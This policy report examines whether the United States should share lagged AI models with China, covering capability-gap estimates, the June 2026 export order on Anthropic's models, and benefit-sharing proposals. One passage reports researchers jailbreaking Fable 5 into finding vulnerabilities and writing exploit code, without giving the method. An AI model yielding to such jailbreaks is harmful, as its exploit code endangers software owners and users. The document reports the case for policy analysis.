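DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of only about two months, and the choice of tests explains much of the disagreement with CAISI's estimate. V4 Pro came within three points of GPT-5.5 on three sets of mathematics problems, but it scored 44 percent to GPT-5.5's 78 on a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another programming language. CAISI committed to its tests before it saw the results, and developers can't train their models on private questions, so its estimate is probably the better guide to unfamiliar work.

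Britain's AISI found a smaller gap, but it looked only at cyber skills. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also had models attack simulated company networks, including one that it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. On those networks, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer of those tests. Through most of 2025, it had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months.

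Kimi K3 then appeared to close most of the gap. It beat leading American models on some benchmarks, and analysts quoted in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) described a gap of "weeks". Within days, CAISI and AISI published a joint test of how well K3 could turn a known software flaw into a working attack. K3 scored 32.2 percent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

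The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raised distillation as a possible explanation for the gap. That is plausible, because a model trained on an American model's answers would learn little about attacks if the American model refuses to help with them. If distillation is the explanation, China lags most in the areas that American companies guard most carefully. Those are the areas where an older model would help China most and where the United States would be least willing to share one.

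AISI's latest results suggest the gap has stayed about the same. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026) reports that Moonshot's October model matched Anthropic's June model on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Neither model completed the hardest network. Epoch AI's estimate, in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, is at the upper end of AISI's range.

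| Source | Chinese model | Roughly equal to | Gap | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5 | About 8 months | Cyber, software, science, reasoning and mathematics |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 or 4.5 | 4 to 7 months | Cyber |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | The best closed models of the time | 6 to 7 months | Cyber |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | 4 to 5 months | Cyber |

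AISI and Epoch AI compared open-weight models with closed ones, so their figures estimate China's lag only because the leading open-weight models are Chinese. All four estimates also leave out unreleased models, so the true gap could be longer or shorter.

If China is four to eight months behind, a six-month-old American model would be at best two months ahead of China's own and at worst two months behind. The two latest versions of OpenAI's Astra came out 75 days apart, so sharing the previous version would move China forward by one and a half to five and a half months. That offer would be much more tempting to China and much riskier to make.

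The older American model is also more expensive. AISI calculated that one long attack on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The DeepSeek model didn't get as far, but many customers with simpler work would choose it.

### Chips may be worth more than an older model

Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers within days of releasing K3. The company wrote on 19 July that demand had nearly reached its capacity. Many users found K3 noticeably slower than the leading American models, and Shen reported that Chinese laboratories in general were short of computing power.

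The suspension alone is modest evidence of a lasting shortage, because a popular launch can overwhelm any company. Lian Jye Su, an analyst quoted in ABC News' *China's new AI model halts new subscriptions as demand swamps capacity* (2026), said Moonshot did not have enough chips for the surge, but thought it had probably suspended new subscriptions mainly because it had not expected K3 to be so popular.

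Later delays suggest a more persistent problem. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) links to the outlet's report that American limits on computing could delay Z.ai's next model from November into 2027. The same limits could increase the time between Moonshot's releases from 6 months to 12 or more.

A laboratory in this position already has more demand for its model than it can serve. The weights of an older American model would not give it more chips, and if that model were as large as K3, each copy would also fill 20 H200s. The weights would ease the shortage only if the American model did the same work with much less computing. By contrast, with 10,000 more H200s, the laboratory could hold 500 more copies of K3 or use the chips to train K3's successor.

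API access is different, because the leader's data centres do the computing. If Chinese offices and hospitals sent their questions to American servers, China could use more of its own chips for training. API access is therefore partly an export of computing power, even if no chip crosses the border. It would also take paying customers from Moonshot and its Chinese competitors, which need the income to develop their next models. Beijing faced a similar choice over the H200, and mostly protected its own producers.

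## What happened when the United States restricted access to its newest AI models?

For 18 days in June 2026, Anthropic's customers could use only its older models, because the US government had barred foreigners from the two newest. This is the closest thing so far to a trial of lagged access, though nobody planned it as one. America's allies used the older models while pressing Washington for the newer ones. China had little reason to respond, since Anthropic already did not sell to it.

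### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They were the same model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards. Fable 5 went on general sale, while Mythos 5 went to a small number of organisations for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order suspended access to both models for any foreign national, even one living in the United States or working for Anthropic.

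Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality at short notice, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It kept selling its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.6 had come out around February, so Opus 4.8 was at most a few months old. Most customers lost a model they had used for three days and went back to the models they had used the week before.

The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had persuaded Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could also write the exploit.

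The administration's side considered the threat much more serious. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, who had by then left his post as White House AI adviser, said that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. The Council on Foreign Relations mentions another explanation, that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission. If that is right, the dispute was partly about which allies could have the model.

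On 26 June Commerce restored access for some American organisations. It exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement, but only for Mythos 5, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Four days later Commerce dropped the requirement for both models.

| Period in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | Older Claude models |
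|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | General public | A few selected organisations | On sale |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers | On sale |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | Approved American organisations | On sale |
| From 1 July | General public | Approved American organisations, with talks on adding others | On sale |

Fable 5 came back slightly more restricted. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the reported jailbreak more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead, so an ordinary user gets the newest model for most purposes and an older one for some cybersecurity questions. Anthropic can combine the two kinds of downgrade only because it keeps the weights.

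OpenAI soon faced similar pressure. On 26 June it limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration cleared a general release on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). An executive order of 2 June had stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing of new models, but the think tank argues that the treatment of Anthropic made cooperation voluntary "in name only".

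### Is using a model an export?

When a customer in Paris uses Fable 5, only a question and an answer cross the border. Lawyers doubted that the Commerce Department had the power to treat this as an export.

Commerce had used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to a single company that it now needs a licence, effective immediately. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies exporting chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Those letters concerned particular buyers, but this one covered every foreigner.

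The letter to Anthropic cited two legal grounds. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation meant to keep American products from the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

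Commerce's own advice also counted against it. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had said that using software remotely is not an export if the customer receives no underlying technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests members thought Commerce did not yet have that power.

Commerce could reply that giving a competitor Fable's answers might amount to handing over the technology, since the competitor could use them for distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak because the export rules already cover a similar case. Giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program does not count as an export, even though a skilled programmer can laboriously work out the source code from it, so it is hard to see why distillation should count.

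Rozenshtein finds the government's authority more plausible. The regulations define technology broadly enough that an answer explaining how to build a cyber weapon might need a licence. This would justify blocking dangerous answers, but it would justify blocking all foreign use only if Anthropic's safeguards could not be trusted to catch those answers. The two sides disagreed about whether the safeguards could be trusted.

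An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the requirement a week later, before the courts had settled the question. According to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*, Commerce kept the power to restrict access again.

Foreign buyers of AI models know less about what the US will restrict than foreign buyers of chips do. The chip rules set numerical limits that Nvidia could design for, though Washington later banned the resulting chips. Anthropic's customers had no published standard for how capable a model could be, or how serious a jailbreak had to be, before the government would intervene.

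### Allies ask for the newer model

The leaders of the G7, a group of large democracies, met in Evian, France, three days after the order. They discussed a scheme that would let "trusted partners", either countries or companies, use the restricted models to strengthen their cyber defences. President Emmanuel Macron argued that the United States had an interest in sharing, because nobody would buy American AI if Washington might shut it off at any moment (Stargardter, 2026, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said it was in both sides' interest for the EU to use the best models.

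Europeans had lost little in practice. Few companies could have come to depend on Fable 5 in three days, and access to Mythos was already limited. According to The Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies* (2026), Anthropic had given Mythos to selected organisations, including some in healthcare, power and water, in more than 15 countries before the order. But as late as May, apparently no EU government or company had it, according to Tech Brew's *AI access becomes diplomatic currency*.

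The EU did have a substitute, because in May OpenAI had offered European partners GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of its latest model for vetted cybersecurity defenders. In Tech Brew's view, the offer was as much about competing with Anthropic as about diplomacy. Such competition makes it harder for a leading country to keep allies a fixed distance behind, unless its government controls all of its AI companies.

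The EU remained interested in Mythos even after it had a substitute. On 1 July, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the EU had GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime and looked forward to "intensifying" its talks with Anthropic. Pakistan had refused lesser jets to get the F-16, but using GPT-5.5-Cyber committed the EU to nothing, so it could keep asking for Mythos.

A lag in getting the newest model can also matter much more for cyberdefense than for office work. If attackers get a model that finds flaws an older one misses, a bank that has checked its systems only with the older one remains exposed. Germany's central bank had warned in April that European governments needed to request access to Mythos to protect their financial institutions, when several American banks were already getting it.

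The G7 talks produced no published scheme. In August the White House finished a voluntary framework for reviewing new models before release, but it kept the text secret. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government would qualify for early access as a trusted partner. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know whether the framework ruled out sharing models with foreign governments.

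The EU nevertheless got access after three months of negotiation. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) reported this on 10 September, and the model was presumably Mythos 5. About a month later, the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5 in AISI's cyber tests. The ability Europe had negotiated for was then available to anyone with enough chips.

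### Did Europe start building its own?

The order intensified an existing European debate about dependence on American AI. The next day, Euronews' *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026) used "wake-up call" in its headline. On 21 June the German interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, said Germany and France were considering a joint response to strengthen European autonomy, according to Skai.gr's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026). On 7 July the Commission proposed an AI cybersecurity plan, which Euronews' *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026) linked to Europe's reliance on American companies.

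Evidence that Europe spent money because of the order is harder to find. The Commission wanted to build AI "gigafactories", which are very large computing centres, and had proposed laws to support European cloud, AI and chip companies. But Stargardter described these plans on 17 June, five days after the order, so officials must have prepared them earlier. The order may have made them easier to pass or fund, but any such effect would take years to show.

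Europe also moved closer to the United States in some ways. In late June the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies of minerals and other materials for AI. A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, told Axios that governments had decided to work with American technology where they could and "build around what we can't". Cohere would benefit from this approach, but his description fits the EU's actions that summer.

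An article in Lawfare argued that the order led foreign governments and businesses to see American AI as a risk, and that the most available alternatives were open Chinese models. It cited OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2 percent of its traffic in late 2024 to about 61 percent of use among the top models in 2026. That growth began long before the order, though, and the low price of Chinese models probably explains much of it.

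A case from July shows more directly how restrictions can send users to a Chinese model. Duncan's *As China advances in AI, Trump faces a new test* recounts that when hackers attacked the American company Hugging Face, safeguards on commercial AI tools hampered its defence, so it turned to a Chinese model. The obstacle was a limit on what the tools could be used for, not the age of the models. But the company did not have to wait for an American developer to relax that limit, because it could use a less restricted model from China.

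### Why rivals might respond differently

Europe's response is weak evidence about what China would do with an older model. The Fable 5 ban lasted less than three weeks, far too short for a government to start or cancel an AI programme. Americans also lost access to Fable 5, so the ban gave them no advantage that a competitor might have felt it had to match.

Mythos 5 is a slightly better test. Approved American organisations could use it from 26 June, while the EU apparently waited until September. But even in the United States only a small number of organisations had it, and the European governments asking for it were clients that relied on American technology and, in many cases, American military protection. None was close to overtaking the United States in AI, and asking Washington for access was much cheaper for them than trying to train a comparable model.

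The order hardly changed China's position. Anthropic did not sell Claude there, so the order at most interrupted unauthorised use of Fable 5, and Chinese developers who wanted to distil Claude could still try with Opus 4.8. The order also gave no country a model it had previously lacked, so it could not show whether a rival that received an older model would lose interest in building its own.

The episode is more informative about the risk of being cut off. Washington blocked its closest allies' access within hours and without warning, over a dispute with one company, so Chinese officials would have little reason to expect better treatment in a crisis.

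However, the order did not restrict Anthropic's older models, so a country with access only to those would have lost nothing. Governments worry most about what the newest models can do, so access to an older one may be safer from this kind of intervention. But it would be no safer if the leading country cut off supply to punish its rival, and Commerce's legal argument could apply to a model of any age.

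### Rules based on what others already have

If Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5, as Anthropic reported, denying foreigners access to Fable 5 did little to keep that ability from them. An American rule and a later proposal applied this principle of foreign availability to AI models, but the government never enforced the rule and has not adopted the proposal.

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025. Its best-known provisions limited chip exports, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* also added a control on the weights of closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. The control did not cover open-weight models, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*.

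Exempting open weights makes sense because licensing can't restrict access to a file that anyone can download. Oddly, though, the exemption meant that a developer could have needed a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer but not to publish them for the whole world.

The rule also did not restrict API access. A leader offering an older model could have sold access over the internet without a licence, but might have needed one to hand over the weights. That distinction fits the difference in risk between the two. In June 2026, however, Commerce restricted API access.

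Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, which it said would have stifled American innovation. Commerce never enforced the rule, so there is no evidence of how foreign buyers or rivals would have responded.

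The later proposal would have compared American models with Chinese ones. On 13 July 2026 The Washington Post reported that officials and AI companies were discussing a framework for releasing American open models, under which a model no more capable than the leading Chinese open models might get a simpler review. *Behind the "Chinese Model Reference Line" Rumor* traces how others exaggerated this into a claim that American models would be banned from surpassing Chinese ones. The original report relied on one anonymous source. No draft was public, and nobody had said which abilities officials would compare.

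Under a reference level of this kind, American companies could easily publish whatever Chinese companies had already matched, so the permitted level would rise with each better Chinese release. It would stop rising if Chinese companies stopped publishing their weights.

Models released under such a rule would add little to what Chinese laboratories already had, so they would give those laboratories no reason to stop building their own. The rule's effect would also depend heavily on the choice of test. Kimi K3 lagged much further in cyberattacks than on some other tests, so a level based on its best scores could have let American companies publish much better hacking tools than China had. An American model with equal scores might still be more reliable or easier to use.

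The idea seems to have gone no further. The day after the report, an unnamed senior official did not rule out action on open models, according to Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open-source AI models* (2026). But the August framework excluded open models, so American developers did not need a Chinese benchmark to get easier treatment. It also stated that nothing in it restricted open models after release.

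That exemption may not last. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that on the day officials showed the framework to AI companies, they also said they were considering extending it to open-weight models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), citing American reports, added that an exempt model might face review later if its abilities suddenly improved. Officials would then need some way to decide which open models were too capable to publish freely, and might again compare them with China's.

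## What terms have been proposed for sharing AI models with rivals, and would they hold?

Proposals for sharing AI with a rival have come mostly from researchers, who disagree about whether the rival should stay behind. Few of the proposals mention older models. The most detailed plan would let other countries catch up completely, while Anthropic wants Chinese laboratories to get less from the United States than they already do. No government is known to have offered a rival an older model.

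### Trading AI for agreements

Under strategic benefit-sharing, the United States could offer other countries AI in return for agreements. An ally might get monitored access to its best private models in return for preventing the spread of AI weapons. A competitor might get models built for a narrow defensive purpose in return for halting its most dangerous development and not stealing American weights. This is the only proposal that explicitly includes lagged models, which would be one to three generations behind the best. Even those could outperform any model on public sale if American companies kept their newest models secret.

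The idea comes with a distinction between sharing benefits and sharing power. Medical software is a benefit, because it makes the recipient better off without changing which country is stronger. Model weights, offensive weapons and a veto over the leader's most important AI decisions are forms of power. A country that had to close its own frontier programme would probably insist on a share of power, since otherwise it would have little left if the leader broke the deal.

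Lagged API access is mostly a benefit, so by this reasoning it could persuade a rival to make small concessions but probably not to end its programme. The distinction also depends on how far behind the rival is, since an older model could be a big advance for a rival that is far behind but worthless to one that is close.

Dennis, Manning, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, write mainly about poorer countries, but they also consider rivals. They suggest that the United States, if it became extremely dominant in AI, might share some of the benefits with competitors under strict conditions, to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests were safe. They also warn that technology which narrows the gap could draw a country that is behind into a race it would otherwise have avoided. They suggest widening access to models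 through lower running costs, subsidies and lower prices. None of these depends on a model's age, so applying their argument to older models extends it.

### Letting everyone catch up

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, does not want a lasting gap between the leading AI developers and their rivals. His team at the AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, from 2030 to 2040. It recommends a deal called Plan A, which would ban the very rapid progress that could come from AI automating AI research and require companies to publish how they train their models. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), Kokotajlo said these two rules would naturally let other companies and countries reach the frontier.

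Plan A is therefore close to the opposite of a lagged offer, because a laboratory that knows how to train a current model has little use for last year's. If the deal collapsed, each side could destroy the data centres the other had built since signing it. To make this possible, the data centres could have remote kill switches or be built in third countries, with American ones in Mongolia, for example, and Chinese ones in Canada. Both sides would then have roughly the computing power they started with. Kokotajlo's team puts the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5 to 20 percent.

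Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He expects this to slow China too, because Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress.

### Giving China less

Anthropic also believes that Chinese laboratories depend on American work, but it wants to use this dependence to widen the American lead. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they act soon. It attributes China's current position partly to Chinese laboratories' access to American chips, which they smuggle in or rent abroad, and American models, which they distil and use as research tools. Anthropic wants the government to restrict access to both.

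The essay does not discuss offering China older models, but its argument about research tools would apply to them. It also cites a Chinese cloud executive who dismissed the worry that American chip imports would slow China's drive for self-sufficiency. Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories, so it would gain commercially from this policy. METR's evidence that AI speeds up AI research gives the argument some support from outside the company.

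Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety and says they will go best if the United States has a large lead. A large lead would also make an older American model worth more to China. At present, a six-month-old model would advance China by at most about two months. If China were 12 to 24 months behind, the same model would advance it by 6 to 18 months. So if Anthropic's policy worked, the United States could make a much more attractive offer, but it would give up much more of its lead by doing so.

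### Would Beijing accept second place?

Sharing only older models would require the recipient to stay behind, and China may not agree to that on any terms. China has caught up in many industries since 1990, so its leaders have reason to think they can do the same in AI. According to China's official history, foreign powers were also able to exploit the country for a century because it was technologically backward. Beijing might therefore accept a ceiling that applied equally to both countries but reject terms that kept China permanently behind.

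In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that a deal preserving a decisive American advantage would look to Beijing like "technologically enforced containment". Under an equal deal, Washington would object most to the concessions that China would find most attractive, such as time to catch up. Friedman adds that Chinese leaders might fully understand the dangers of AI and still prefer a weaker AI industry that they control.

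History partly supports this view. The Soviet Union first agreed to limit its long-range nuclear missiles in 1972, when it had roughly caught up with the United States. But in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan accepted a limit of three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain or the United States. In return, both countries agreed not to build new fortifications in much of the western Pacific. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty.

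A rival can therefore accept second place for a time if it gets enough in return. But the naval treaty also limited the British and American fleets, whereas an offer to share older models would leave the leader free to advance.

### How far behind should the model be?

The simplest term is a fixed lag, such as six months. The best evidence that a lag could work is Taiwan, which cut the order for its own fighter by almost half after buying an older model of the American F-16. But Taiwan was a client that needed to defend itself and had no ambition to build the world's best fighter.

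China's purchases of Russian fighter jets are evidence against sharing AI models at a fixed lag. China used the Su-27, which was seven years old, to develop its own J-11B, and it kept building its own jets even after Russia sold it the much better Su-35. Beijing also blocked most imports of Nvidia's H200 chips, which were one generation behind.

A shrinking lag might be more attractive than a fixed one. Jordan avoided buying the F-20 partly because it feared that accepting a lesser jet would hurt its chances of getting the F-16. A published schedule of improvements would remove that worry. However, when the United States offered three Gulf states a similar path to an advanced fighter in 1983, none bought the lesser jet. If a lag keeps shrinking, the leader eventually loses its lead. Kokotajlo wants that outcome, but it defeats the purpose of a lagged offer.

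Any agreed lag also needs a starting date. If the lag runs from a model's public release, the leader can lengthen the actual gap by keeping its best model private. If it runs from the end of training, the recipient needs a way to find out when training ended.

A lag fixed in months also matters more if AI progress speeds up. With time horizons doubling every 3.6 months, a six-month-old model can do tasks about a third as long as the newest model can. If time horizons doubled every two months, it could do tasks only an eighth as long. The recipient would fall further behind in ability without either side breaking the agreement.

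### Could the leader guarantee supply?

A rival that stopped developing its own models would need a steady supply of newer ones, because each would soon be out of date. The leader could promise in a treaty to keep sending them. Such promises can work between friendly countries. The United States aims to support the weapons it sells for as long as the customer uses them, and Israel presumably found it easier to cancel its Lavi fighter because it expected to keep getting American jets.

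China has much less reason to trust an American promise. The H20 chip met Washington's published limits, but Washington stopped its sale anyway. In June 2026, Washington cut even its allies off from Anthropic's newest models. The United States also withheld F-16s that Pakistan had already ordered.

Dennis and colleagues point out that a country that plans around promised benefits can become more vulnerable if the leader withdraws them. They also note that rich countries often fall short of their promises on foreign aid. The United Nations has long asked them to give 0.7 percent of national income, but in 2023 only five of 31 exceeded that target.

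A deposit could make the promise more believable. The leader would place something valuable with a third party, which would hand it to the rival if the leader stopped supply. In the earlier numerical example, building its own model was worth 40 to the rival. Stopping was worth 60 if supply continued, but only 20 if the leader cut it off. A deposit worth 20 would raise that last figure to 40, so stopping would never be worse than building:

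| Chance of a cut-off | Value of stopping, no deposit | With a deposit worth 10 | With a deposit worth 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 50 | 52.5 | 55 |
| 50% | 40 | 45 | 50 |
| 75% | 30 | 37.5 | 45 |
| 100% | 20 | 30 | 40 |

The leader would not want to lose its deposit for cutting off a rival that had cheated, so someone would have to judge whether the rival had cheated. The United States and China have no court that both would trust to decide this. It is also hard to think of a deposit that would compensate the rival for having no frontier model during a war.

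Guarantees also weaken as AI becomes more powerful. A leader with a decisive military advantage could break any promise with little fear of the consequences. A rival that expected this would want to keep its own programme, however generous the terms.

### API access or weights?

Syria once accepted an arrangement much like API access. Soviet crews operated its SA-5 missiles, and for about two years Soviet officers decided when to fire them. Egypt's President Sadat refused aircraft on similar terms.

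Syria wanted protection, which Moscow was willing to provide, but Egypt wanted to be able to attack Israel when it chose. A Chinese hospital using an American model through an API would resemble Syria, because its interests would rarely conflict with the provider's. The Chinese army would resemble Egypt and would probably insist on having its own model.

For the leader in AI, the Soviet R-2 missile is a strong reason not to share model weights, because China flew its own copy less than three years after receiving the original. Giving a rival API access is more like selling it finished fighter engines, as Russia did with China, though distillation makes an API easier to learn from than an engine.

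China kept funding its own engine throughout, so Russia's refusal to share the technology slowed China without removing its reason to build one. API access would probably give China a similar reason to build its own models. Dennis and colleagues warn that a leader could wait until a country depended on its models and then threaten to withdraw them unless the country changed its policies. Chinese companies would also send their questions to an American competitor.

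Sharing the weights would solve these problems for the rival, but it would give the leader less control over how the rival used the model. The leader could still withhold the next generation if the rival broke the agreement. That threat would be weak if the rival had already used the shared model to improve its own.

### Could the recipient agree to stop?

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which opened for signature in 1968, is the best-known exchange of technology for restraint. Its members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire any and allow inspectors to check their nuclear material. In return, they are promised access to civilian nuclear technology, and the members with nuclear weapons promise to negotiate towards disarmament. Almost every country has joined, and only a few have built nuclear weapons since.

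However, the treaty did not require the leading powers' main rivals to give up their weapons. It recognised five nuclear states that had tested a bomb before 1967, including China, which joined only in 1992. The treaty is therefore better evidence about countries that had not yet built a bomb than about a close competitor. Dennis and colleagues add that the inequality between nuclear and non-nuclear states has become more contentious.

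Civilian technology has helped some countries build nuclear weapons. India, which never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. An AI model would be at least as hard to limit to peaceful purposes, and it could also help develop its successor.

Among the arms cases, Israel's Lavi fighter best supports trading technology for restraint. The United States offered Israel alternatives if it cancelled the Lavi, and Israel cancelled it. Israel's compliance was easy to check, because nobody can build and fly hundreds of fighters in secret. But the United States was paying for much of the Lavi, which gave it far more influence than it has over Chinese AI.

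Pakistan is the clearest warning that such terms may not hold. From 1985, American law allowed military aid to Pakistan only if the president certified each year that it had no nuclear device. Presidents kept certifying this until 1990 because they needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, and Pakistan received F-16s while its nuclear programme advanced. An agreement on AI could fail in the same way, even with good inspections, if the leading country had other reasons to ignore what the inspectors found.

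Those inspections may be possible. Kokotajlo's team estimates that about 99 percent of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that countries could declare, and that the first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion. Friedman replies that, by the project's own assessment, many of the necessary systems do not yet exist. He also argues that detecting a violation does not give either side a reason to keep the agreement as the balance of power changes.

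An offer to share older models would create an extra problem for inspectors. The recipient would need many chips to run the shared model, and inspectors would have to make sure it was not using the same chips to train a new one. Training is becoming harder to distinguish from ordinary use, since much of modern training consists of a model writing answers, as it does for customers.

Stafford and Trager's model gives some support to trading technology for a halt in research, a deal that appeals to the laggard partly because the leader keeps sharing. But only China would have to promise to stop and open its data centres to inspection. Plan A would require much more of the United States, but Beijing might find it easier to accept because it would impose the same limits on both countries.

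### Would China let the models in?

China controls which AI services its public can use. Since August 2023, companies offering services that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The rules require them to uphold "core socialist values" and allow regulators to block foreign services that do not comply. Under guidance issued in 2024, companies building a public service on someone else's model were to choose one that the authorities had registered. Apple offers ChatGPT on iPhones elsewhere, but it chose Alibaba as its AI partner in China.

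An American company could try to register an older model, but it would have to train the model to give acceptable answers about subjects such as Taiwan. Chinese developers would also lobby against a foreign competitor. Beijing protected Huawei and other chipmakers by rationing the H200, and it could protect Moonshot and DeepSeek the same way.

The 2023 rules do not apply to AI that companies or research institutes use without offering it to the public. Beijing could therefore keep an American model out of phones and search engines while letting laboratories use it for research. This would be the worst outcome for the United States, because the model would speed up Chinese AI development without taking customers from Chinese companies. Beijing made a similar exception when it let leading companies import some H200s for training.

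Beijing has shown more interest in the newest American models. Semafor's *AI tensions loom over Trump Xi meeting*, citing The New York Times, reported that Anthropic had refused to give Beijing access to a model the company considered too risky to release. Anthropic refused in April 2026, while it was giving selected partners early access to Mythos Preview. China's exclusion raised fears that attackers could use the model against Chinese software and banks, according to Republic World's *Trump–Xi Summit Puts AI Rivalry in Spotlight Amid Mythos Model Shockwaves*. An older model would do little to calm those fears if it missed the flaws that the newer one could find.

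China may also start to withhold its own best models. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported in July that officials had discussed new export limits with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. If those companies stopped publishing weights, American laboratories would find it harder to judge how far behind China was, and so how old a model should be before it is shared.

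### What the United States and China have discussed

In May 2026, Trump and Xi discussed an official dialogue on AI but did not set one up. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and announced that the dialogue had begun. The United States proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security.

Distillation was a more difficult subject. On 8 September, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models, which China denied. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, quoted a consultant who thought future meetings could address distillation. They also reported that Beijing had objected to measures that could restrict its ability to catch up, and a verified limit on Chinese AI development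 would restrict it.

Xi visited Washington later that week. Looser chip controls were among his main requests, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) that the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold another AI dialogue in November.

Bessent said on 10 November that the next talks would also cover how to test AI models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

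Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reported that they did not settle their disputes over AI chips and export controls. The United States had tightened its chip rules just before the meeting.

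As far as is publicly known, Chinese access to American models did not come up in either round of talks. It might come up if the two governments negotiate over distillation, because some authorised access in return would give China more reason to stop unauthorised copying.
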